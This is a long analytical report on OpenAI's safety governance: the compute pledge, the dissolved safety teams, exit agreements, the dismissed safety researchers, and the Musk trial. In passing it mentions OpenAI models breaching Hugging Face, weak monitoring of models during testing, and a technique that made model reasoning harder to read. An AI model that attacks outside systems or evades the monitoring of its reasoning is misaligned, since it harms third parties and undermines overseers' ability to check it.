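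OpenAI answered that it would continue to uphold its promise, NDTV reported, but it gave no amount. It told the senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than a single team. On August 1, Altman posted that "as we said last july" OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

OpenAI was right that it had never pledged the computing power to one team, so saying it promised Leike's team a fifth of its chips overstates the promise. But in July 2023 it had reserved that power for superintelligence alignment and described its other safety work separately. Altman's broader version is much easier to satisfy, because it could include tests and filters that OpenAI needs anyway to sell its products.

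### One allocation, four verdicts

Suppose a company makes the same pledge when it has secured 1,000 units of computing power. In each of the next four years, it gives 10 units to its superintelligence team, 15 to other teams working on the same problem, and 30 to safety work on its current products. It also keeps buying chips. It uses 800 units in the first year and doubles its use each year after that, for a total of 12,000 units over the four years.

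| Reading of the pledge | Units owed over four years | Units delivered | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of what it had secured, for safety work of any kind | 200 | 220 | Yes |
| 20% of what it had secured, for superintelligence alignment by any team | 200 | 100 | No |
| 20% of what it had secured, for the superintelligence team alone | 200 | 40 | No |
| 20% of everything it uses, for safety work of any kind | 2,400 | 220 | No |

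OpenAI's claim that it beat its target and the team's complaint that it got a fifth of what it expected can both be true. Altman's version matches the reading on which the company kept its word, but OpenAI's original wording is closest to the reading on which it delivered half of what it pledged.

Timing makes the pledge even harder to judge. Suppose the company intends to give the team all 200 units, but allows it only 10 a year for the first three years. After one year the team has received 1% of the original 1,000 units, and a member who resigns then will be sure that the company has cheated. The company can still keep its pledge by providing the other 170 units in the fourth year. By then the company has grown so much that 170 units is less than 3% of its annual use, a far smaller share than the pledge first suggested.

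The four years in OpenAI's pledge end in July 2027, so on this reading it has not yet missed its deadline. But after ten months it dissolved the Superalignment team, which it had called its "chief basic research bet". If it planned to deliver most of the computing power late in the four years, it would need to say which teams are now due to receive it.

### Why leaders refused the team's requests

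Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the OpenAI board majority that fired Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. That suggests internal politics were to blame. One source said instead that the team had been short of computing power from the start. If so, the failed firing may have worsened the shortage but did not cause it.

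Leike blamed the company's priorities, and Altman and Brockman came close to agreeing with him, in different terms. Their reply emphasized rigorous testing and tight feedback, which Kahn took as a preference for testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Altman later told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't match" much of traditional AI safety. This remark is better evidence of motive than a researcher's guess about why a request failed, because Altman helped set the priorities and the remark does him little good with people who care about safety. On this account, OpenAI's leaders did not value the research enough to give up chips for it. It is harder to know whether they already felt that way when they made the pledge.

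A general shortage of chips could also explain some of the refusals, since other research groups presumably wanted more too. The quarterly budgets, the requests for extra computing power and the reasons for each refusal would show whether the leaders treated this team worse than others. A planning document from before July 2023 would be even more useful. If it divided the 20% among teams and years, outsiders could compare it with the budgets. If no such plan existed, the company made the pledge without working out how to keep it. Even the staff may not know, as a former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so compartmentalized that they "could never really tell what we had promised".

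### The teams after Superalignment

OpenAI's decision to merge the Superalignment researchers into its other research had some outside support. Several AI safety experts told The Information in May 2024 that separating the team from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the start. OpenAI has since made similar arguments for other reorganizations.

In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned at the same time. In a message reproduced in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he wrote that the team's economists would move under the chief economist and the others would join various teams. He said he was leaving mainly to publish more freely. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was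 ready for AGI, a view he said OpenAI's leaders would not find controversial. He didn't blame commercial pressure for the end of his team. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Some of Brundage's projects went to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI closed that team too in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist" but had left the company by August. In July, after the safety chief Johannes Heidecke decided to leave, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had merged safety into research.

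In most of these cases OpenAI broke up the team when its leader left or changed jobs. It may build safety teams around particular people and see little reason to keep a team once that person goes. That would be less sinister than a campaign against safety work, but a company that cared enough about the work could have appointed a successor, as OpenAI repeatedly did for Preparedness. Aleksander Mądry lost the post of head in July 2024, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave it up in 2025, and OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for it in February 2026. Because the team survived earlier changes of head, Scandinaro's departure from the post is not enough by itself to show that OpenAI disbanded it.

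### The dispute over "disbanded"

OpenAI set up a Preparedness team under its first safety framework to judge whether models could cause catastrophes and to design protections, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget and The Next Web had both repeated the story. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget reversed its headline, apologized, and wrote that it understood Scandinaro's removal as head to be the only change. The Next Web added the denial to its article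 but kept the original text, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Neither side disputes that senior staff now divide the Preparedness work by subject, with different people responsible for biology and for cybersecurity. Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness but still works at OpenAI, on the consequences of AI that improves itself. Nobody seems to have lost their job in the change. The two sides disagree about whether the people who do the Preparedness work still form a team.

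The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had assigned the Preparedness team's work to senior staff in existing teams, which would mean that the team no longer existed even if its work continued. If Engadget was right that the only change was the loss of the team's head, the team still exists. OpenAI's statement is compatible with either account, because it names the subjects and the executive at the top but does not say whether the specialists still share a manager below Jain, a budget or a common list of tasks.

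In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the Preparedness work. This supports OpenAI's claim that little changed in July 2026, but it also suggests that "the Preparedness team" had already become a loose description.

The Next Web worried that no single team now has the whole picture, and wrote that a named team used to decide when a model had reached a critical threshold. The second point goes too far, because under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* the company's leaders already had the final say, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI more plausibly lost a group whose only job was to consider all the evidence together. For example, a biology specialist and a cybersecurity specialist might each find a model just below the danger threshold, and neither would be responsible for asking what it could do with both abilities.

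### Streamlining or integration

Both main explanations for the change come from OpenAI. Engadget reported that the company described it as part of a "streamlining process" before its initial public offering (IPO). Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already closed its video app, Sora. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), a source familiar with the matter said Brockman was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

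Brockman gave the other explanation, that OpenAI's technological advances called for "more robust" safeguards. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, he said that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development." Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had made the same argument to staff in July, writing that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. The argument is reasonable, since engineers may ignore warnings from a separate team, while specialists who work beside them can object before the design is final. Critics answer that safety staff who report to research leaders have less power to delay a launch.

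Chen's memo predates the Financial Times report, so OpenAI did not invent the integration argument to answer bad publicity. The company had also been spreading preparedness work among teams since at least 2025. This suggests that its research leaders sincerely preferred to integrate the work. But if all the specialists report to the head of safety, as OpenAI said in its denial, it is less clear how much closer they now are to the people building models. Most of the integration may have happened in senior management, when Glaese took charge of both research and safety.

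Cost-cutting is a weak explanation for the change, because nobody lost a job. The coming share sale might explain the timing, since a company about to seek investors has reasons to simplify its structure and fill leadership posts quickly. Perhaps OpenAI's leaders had wanted the change for some time and a wider reorganization gave them the opportunity. That is an inference from dates and executives' statements, and no insider has confirmed it.

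Other insiders add little about motive. One source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball", which describes morale. Leike told the newspaper, much as he had written in 2024, that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favor of shiny products. By then he had been gone for two years and had joined Anthropic, a rival, so he was interpreting the change from outside. Scandinaro probably knows more about the change than anyone else below the top executives, but he still works for OpenAI.

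Staff lists from June and September 2026, with each person's manager, would settle whether OpenAI disbanded the team. To learn why, outsiders would need the reorganization proposal, which would be especially useful if it compared this arrangement with others. Brockman's explanation would look much more credible if the proposal discussed how soon safety staff see new models, but would look like it was added later if the proposal was mostly about presenting a simpler company to investors.

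Two public documents could help sooner. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company organizes its work on catastrophic risk. If the July reorganization materially changed those arrangements, California's SB 53 obliged OpenAI to publish the change. The other is the prospectus for the share sale. Investors can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, so OpenAI's lawyers will have to be more careful than a spokesperson about whether the company has a Preparedness team.

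## Exit agreements, open letters and dismissals: what insiders are free to say

Most of the people who could settle the disputes over OpenAI's computing pledge and its Preparedness team have said nothing about them in public. Until May 2024, anyone who left OpenAI could lose their shares for criticizing the company. OpenAI has since withdrawn that threat, but former employees still have to keep its secrets, and current employees can lose their jobs over what they tell outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and the two sides still disagree about whether the researchers had told outsiders anything they shouldn't have.

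### What departing employees signed

The week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, Vox (2024) published Kelsey Piper's article on OpenAI's exit agreement, which she had seen. According to the passage reproduced by Willison (2024), the agreement forbade former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

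OpenAI's equity documents said that departing employees would have to sign a "general release" to keep their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned by working there. A release is normally a promise not to sue, so a new employee would have little reason to worry about it. But the release OpenAI gave departing employees also contained the lifelong ban on criticism. In two cases that Vox reviewed for a follow-up story, the former employees had seven days to decide whether to sign.

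The ban on mentioning the agreement harmed outsiders' understanding as much as the ban on criticism did. In early 2024, an outsider could see that few former OpenAI employees complained about the company, and might reasonably have concluded that few had complaints. The outsider could not have known about the agreement, which was likely to come to light only if someone refused to sign it, broke it or leaked it.

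Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign the exit agreement when he left in April 2024. The New York Times later put the equity he expected to lose at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Few people would give up that much money for the right to make criticisms they didn't believe, so his refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that his criticisms were correct.

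### Altman's apology and the release of former staff

OpenAI first told Vox that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign exit agreements. Sources close to the company told Vox reporter Kelsey Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

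About a day after the article appeared, Sam Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Admitting that the provision existed went against his own interest, and nobody has disputed it. His claim of ignorance protects him, so it needs other support, and the evidence is mixed. Vox found that Altman had signed the 2023 corporate papers that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. His signature doesn't show that he knew, because chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. But Windows Central quotes a leaked memo in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that "the team did catch this ~month ago". Some people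 in management therefore knew about the problem around the time Kokotajlo left, and OpenAI announced the change only after Vox had published.

OpenAI never canceled anyone's equity, but the threat of cancellation could still have kept people quiet, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that everyone obeys.

On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the ban on criticizing it. OpenAI also dropped the ban from its standard exit paperwork. The release did not cover people with mutual nondisparagement clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them. Companies usually agree to mutual clauses with senior people who have the leverage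 to ask for one. If that was true at OpenAI, some of the people who knew most about its decisions remained bound.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI. According to Whistleblower Network News, the complaint alleged that the company's severance, nondisclosure and employment agreements were illegally restrictive. The whistleblowers said the agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to regulators, and to give up the payments that federal law offers to people who report wrongdoing. If so, the agreements were a bigger legal problem than the ban on criticism, because SEC rules forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to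 make such disclosures.

Anthropic had also used nondisparagement clauses in some severance agreements, as cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong in July 2024. He wrote that Anthropic was removing the clauses, that anyone who had signed one could say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not seem to have tied the clauses to equity people had already earned.

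### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo helped organize an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared on June 4, 2024. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

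Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the letter's premise that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them. Such law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories broke no law. They asked companies to make four commitments:

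1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate by taking away vested economic benefits.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. To support open criticism, so that staff could also raise such concerns in public if they protected trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

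OpenAI had largely met the first request two weeks earlier, at least for equity and the standard exit paperwork. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would have to judge whether the other channels had failed. That employee might be wrong about the danger, or might reveal something valuable to a competitor while describing it. The signatories answered that employees would need to publish only while no adequate process existed, so a company could avoid the problem by setting one up. OpenAI replied to the letter that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and it created an anonymous hotline for staff.

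Platformer's main objection was that the letter's signatories did not connect their worries to specific products or decisions. In the New York Times article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but after the article appeared it told the Times that a small trial of Bing had used an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed the trial beforehand.

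Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the letter gave so few details, and they probably do in part. By June 2024, most former employees could criticize OpenAI, but they still could not reveal the test results, launch plans or computing budgets that would have made their criticism specific. Some insiders clearly had such details. Two weeks before the letter, half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Fortune anonymously who had refused the team's requests for computing power and how often.

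But confidentiality is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The letter was a list of requests to several companies, and thirteen people had to agree on every word, so it would probably have been general even without confidentiality agreements. Confidentiality also doesn't seem to have stopped Kokotajlo from telling the Bing story. If the ban on criticism had been holding back many detailed accusations, more of them should have come out under people's own names that summer, after OpenAI released its former staff from it. Some did, as when Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left within months. But the most detailed stories, including the one about GPT-4o's week of tests, still relied on anonymous sources. Either the remaining confidentiality duties mattered more than the ban on criticism, or people feared for their careers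 whatever their contracts said.

### Whistleblower law in late 2026

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some of the people who might have signed such a letter: employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An AI company may not punish them for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. For a disclosure to be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

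Under California's SB 53, the employee may take the information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The law does not protect disclosures to reporters, the public or nonprofit evaluators such as METR, and it does not cover an engineer on another team who learns something alarming. An older California law protects any employee who tells a manager or the government about a suspected violation of law, but weakening a voluntary policy usually violates no law.

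The European Union's AI Office opened a confidential online channel in November 2025 for reporting violations of the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who make such reports, including contractors and former employees. It also protects some disclosures to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and it is doubtful how much the directive would help someone an American company dismissed in San Francisco.

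US Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about violations of law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and companies could not make them sign those rights away. In October 2026, members of the House were still asking Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers, which suggests that no such federal protection was in force.

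The companies also make promises of their own. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, in which it promised not to retaliate against people who report in good faith. The same month, in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations of the policy. Anthropic also promised not to use nondisparagement clauses in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. These commitments go further than the law in some respects, since they can cover violations of a company's own policy, but the companies can change them.

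None of this gives much protection to someone who wants to explain why a company changed its safety policy. Suppose a company deletes from its framework a laboratory study that it used to require before each release, and says that cheaper tests now give the same answer. A safety team employee who attended the meeting about the change remembers the managers talking mostly about the launch date. If she believes that the next model is dangerous, she can report the danger to the attorney general. If she believes that the published justification is a lie, she could argue that the company has violated SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But most likely the cheaper tests do agree with the study, and the company left out the launch date as a reason. A true but incomplete justification probably violates nothing, so the law probably wouldn't protect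 her for reporting it. If she tells a journalist about the meeting, the company can dismiss her for revealing confidential discussions.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI asked to investigate its models' breach of Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

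On September 1 The Information published an article about Astra, OpenAI's new model, and a technique that reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers can read it for signs of deception or other problems. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. In September its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and suspected that they had told him about OpenAI's model designs.

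On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI answered the next day with a public statement and an internal memo that it shared with reporters. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) include further comments from both sides.

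| Subject | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Astra article | They were not the source, and the article undermined their own work | It suspected them of passing on design details, according to the Journal | Whether the inquiry found the source |
| Korbak's contact with METR | It was his job, and he followed the policies of the time | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Which messages broke which rule |
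| Balesni's work with other companies | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and senior people supported the work | No specific answer | What he shared, and who approved it |
| The executive's inbox | Wang had access for recruiting, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | No specific answer | Whose email it was and what it contained |
| The Signal chats | They never gave confidential information to outsiders | The company had found violations of its rules on sensitive information | What the messages contained |
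| Safety views | The stated reasons were a pretext | The dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Who made the decision, and the findings they relied on |

The two sides disagree most clearly about how clear the rules were. OpenAI said that the researchers had violated "clear policies". The researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". Both statements could be accurate, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing secrets but no settled rule about what an outside investigator may know. The dated written policies from August and September would show how easily the researchers could have made an honest mistake.

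Wang's account would be the easiest to check. She said she had asked the IT department to remove her access to the executive's inbox, that it had not done so, and that the emails appeared in her own inbox with nothing marking them as someone else's. If that is true, OpenAI has her request to the IT department, a log showing when she opened the email, and her message to the executive. Few people would invent a story that their former employer could disprove so easily. But her story covers one email, and OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once.

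Balesni's defense depends on a judgment about what was sensitive. He agrees that he shared material outside the company, as part of an effort to get AI developers to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. He says he checked with his managers and took out the sensitive parts. OpenAI may have thought the rest was still sensitive, especially if it revealed which techniques the company was considering. The letter also mentions a rumor that the three had shared a memo written for the board. They said nobody had raised this with them and they believed it was based on a mistake.

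The Signal chats may be less suspicious than they look. Disappearing messages would suit someone passing on secrets, but security-conscious people also use them for ordinary conversation. OpenAI had given Greenblatt's employer, Redwood, and one other organization access to its records of the Hugging Face breach, so the researchers may have had a legitimate reason to talk to him, though that access did not necessarily cover the design of Astra. The letter does not mention Signal, an important omission if the chats were central to OpenAI's decision. But the researchers may not have known that they were, since Korbak said OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing.

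The more plausible accusation against OpenAI is that it punished the researchers for their contact with outside safety groups. It probably did not punish them simply for their opinions about safety. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up, but 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that popularized the term, Altman himself has backed a slowdown, and OpenAI said it agreed with all the recommendations in the letter. Balesni wrote that on his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. If this is accurate, his contact with those organizations was at least a large part of the reason for his dismissal. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns would still be true, because it would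 have dismissed him for raising them with outside groups.

Other dismissals at OpenAI have followed a similar pattern. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive after she opposed a plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker, which she called "absolutely false".

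These cases have different facts, and two explanations fit them. OpenAI may use its rules as a pretext to remove critics, or it may enforce strict secrecy rules that safety researchers break more often than other staff because their work involves talking to outsiders. OpenAI also had reason to be nervous in September 2026, because the authorities had just arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A list of everyone OpenAI had dismissed for mishandling information, including their roles, would help to tell these explanations apart, and information about people who had broken the same rules and kept their jobs would help even more.

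The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. But in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcement is good evidence against that fear, although it came after weeks of bad publicity and gives little information about why the three employees lost their jobs. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

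Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups, and requested answers by November 13.

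SB 53 might not help the three even if they were telling the truth. As safety staff they probably count as covered employees, but the law does not list METR or Redwood among the recipients of protected disclosures. They would have to show that complaints they made inside the company or to the authorities contributed to their dismissals. If they did, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Outsiders also need to ask whether a company would have changed its safety policy without the improper motive, but they rarely have the internal messages that a court would have.

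### Silence and vagueness as evidence

People who have signed confidentiality agreements will mostly stay silent whether or not there is something to reveal, so their silence is weak evidence. Suppose ten people know whether a company rewrote its framework to meet a launch date, and they would lose their equity by speaking. The chance that all ten stay silent might be 95% if the launch date was the reason and 99% if it was not. Someone who began with even odds and heard nothing should then put the chance that the launch date was the reason at about 49%. If the ten were free to speak, the chance of silence might be 50% if the launch date was the reason and 95% if it was not, and hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 34%.

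The percentages are invented, but they show why it matters exactly what an employee is free to say. After OpenAI released its former staff, their silence about the company in general became somewhat more informative, since they could now call it careless without losing money. The release made little difference to how informative their silence was about the reasons for a particular decision, because those reasons usually remain confidential.

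Constantin reports that House Democrats, citing the New York Times, described warnings from two OpenAI employees in the months before the Hugging Face breach. The employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees had used the internal route that the law and the company's policy encourage, so outsiders heard no complaints even though some people inside were worried. The lawmakers noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

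Vague accusations are also hard to interpret. An employee who has seen a damaging document but cannot describe it may write that the company "puts speed before safety", and so may one who has seen no document and simply dislikes the company's direction. A contract may explain the missing details, so their absence neither discredits the complaint nor shows that the company is hiding something terrible. A detail that others can check, such as the one Kokotajlo gave about Bing, deserves far more weight than the general complaint around it.

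OpenAI's vagueness about the dismissals needs the same caution. Balesni predicted that OpenAI would not write to the three with specific concerns, because the dismissals were "pretextual". But employers often say little about why they dismissed someone, since details can invite a lawsuit or reveal the information they were trying to protect. OpenAI would probably have issued the same statement whether it had good evidence or a pretext. Korbak's claim that he never received the details himself is somewhat stronger evidence of a pretext. OpenAI cannot have withheld them to protect his privacy, and he presumably already knew what he had said to METR. It may have been avoiding legal risk, but it could at least have told him which rule he had broken.

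## Former OpenAI staff in court: Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Some former employees who had criticized the company faced hostile questions there about their claims, which seldom happens when they criticize it in letters or interviews. Former directors and current executives also testified, several of them about how OpenAI had handled safety.

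### The subject of the lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its charitable mission by building a business that made its insiders rich. He also sued Microsoft, which had invested billions, for helping them. According to PBS, OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever and that Musk wanted to hold back a competitor of xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023. In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, sent the claims about the founding mission to a jury, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

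The case depended on what the founders had promised a donor about OpenAI's structure, not on how long OpenAI tests its models or why it rewrote its safety framework. A company's structure doesn't determine how long it tests. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company in May 2024, when testers had a week for GPT-4o, and a company with ordinary shareholders could decide to test for longer.

Musk's lawyers could still use evidence about safety in two ways. OpenAI's mission was to develop AI safely, so careless releases might show that it had abandoned the mission. If Altman had misled his own board about safety reviews, jurors might also doubt his account of what he had promised Musk. Neither argument required anyone to explain why OpenAI had changed a written safety policy.

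### The former employees' brief

On April 11, 2025, a year before the trial, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court for permission to file an amicus brief supporting Musk. In such a brief, people outside a lawsuit offer the judge information or arguments. Their lawyer was Lawrence Lessig of Harvard. Goldman (2025) lists the twelve in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. Most had worked in AI safety or policy, and the group included Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Rosie Campbell.

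The twelve former employees argued that taking control away from the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate" OpenAI's mission. They recalled executives repeatedly stressing that the structure was important to that mission, and said it had helped the company recruit, according to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). The Decoder reported that they called the structure a critical condition for their involvement. In its published charter, OpenAI had also promised to put safety research first and to avoid a race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could lead developers to cut corners.

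Employees are good witnesses to why they took a job and what managers told them. Their recollections make it likely that OpenAI's structure and charter attracted people who worried about AI, but are much weaker evidence of whether the executives believed what they told recruits.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, added a three-page declaration. Unlike a brief, which is a lawyer's argument, a declaration is a written statement that a witness normally signs under penalty of perjury. Markov said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements. He called the charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people and kept them at the company without restraining its growth.

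Markov could report first-hand what Altman told the staff, but to call it a lie he had to know what Altman knew at the time, and the public evidence on that is mixed. He also reasoned that if Altman had lied about the exit agreements, he was probably lying about the charter too, and he took OpenAI's plan to restructure as confirmation. But the record would look much the same by 2025 if executives had believed in the charter when they wrote it and lost interest as the company grew.

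Markov's sincerity is easier to defend. He told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. His job at a rival company gives him some interest in OpenAI losing, though probably a smaller one.

OpenAI did not respond to the allegations about Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. It added that Anthropic had the same structure and that some of the former employees now worked there. In closing arguments in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the nonprofit still controlled the business, so by OpenAI's account, what the twelve former employees had warned against had not happened.

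The judge refused to accept the brief. In a footnote to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. At that stage a judge generally takes the facts in the complaint as given and asks whether the law offers a remedy for them, so new facts from outsiders are of little use. Her refusal does not show whether the former employees were right. People with facts to offer have to do so as witnesses, as Campbell did.

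### Rosie Campbell and the turn to products

Campbell testified for Musk on May 7, 2026. She joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI Readiness team, which the company closed in 2024. She said OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she arrived but became "more like a product-focused organization," according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reported that about half of her team left rather than take other jobs at OpenAI. Two directors resigned after Altman's firing and return in November 2023, and Campbell was concerned that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience," The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

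Few would dispute that OpenAI became more of a product company after it released ChatGPT, but it is less clear that this is why it closed Campbell's team. Miles Brundage, who led the team, did not blame commercial pressure when he left. Business Insider's headline for Campbell's testimony was that she quit over safety, but The Mendocino Voice reported that she left because she saw no other job at OpenAI that would let her do the work she wanted. She thought the mission would be hard to achieve without that work.

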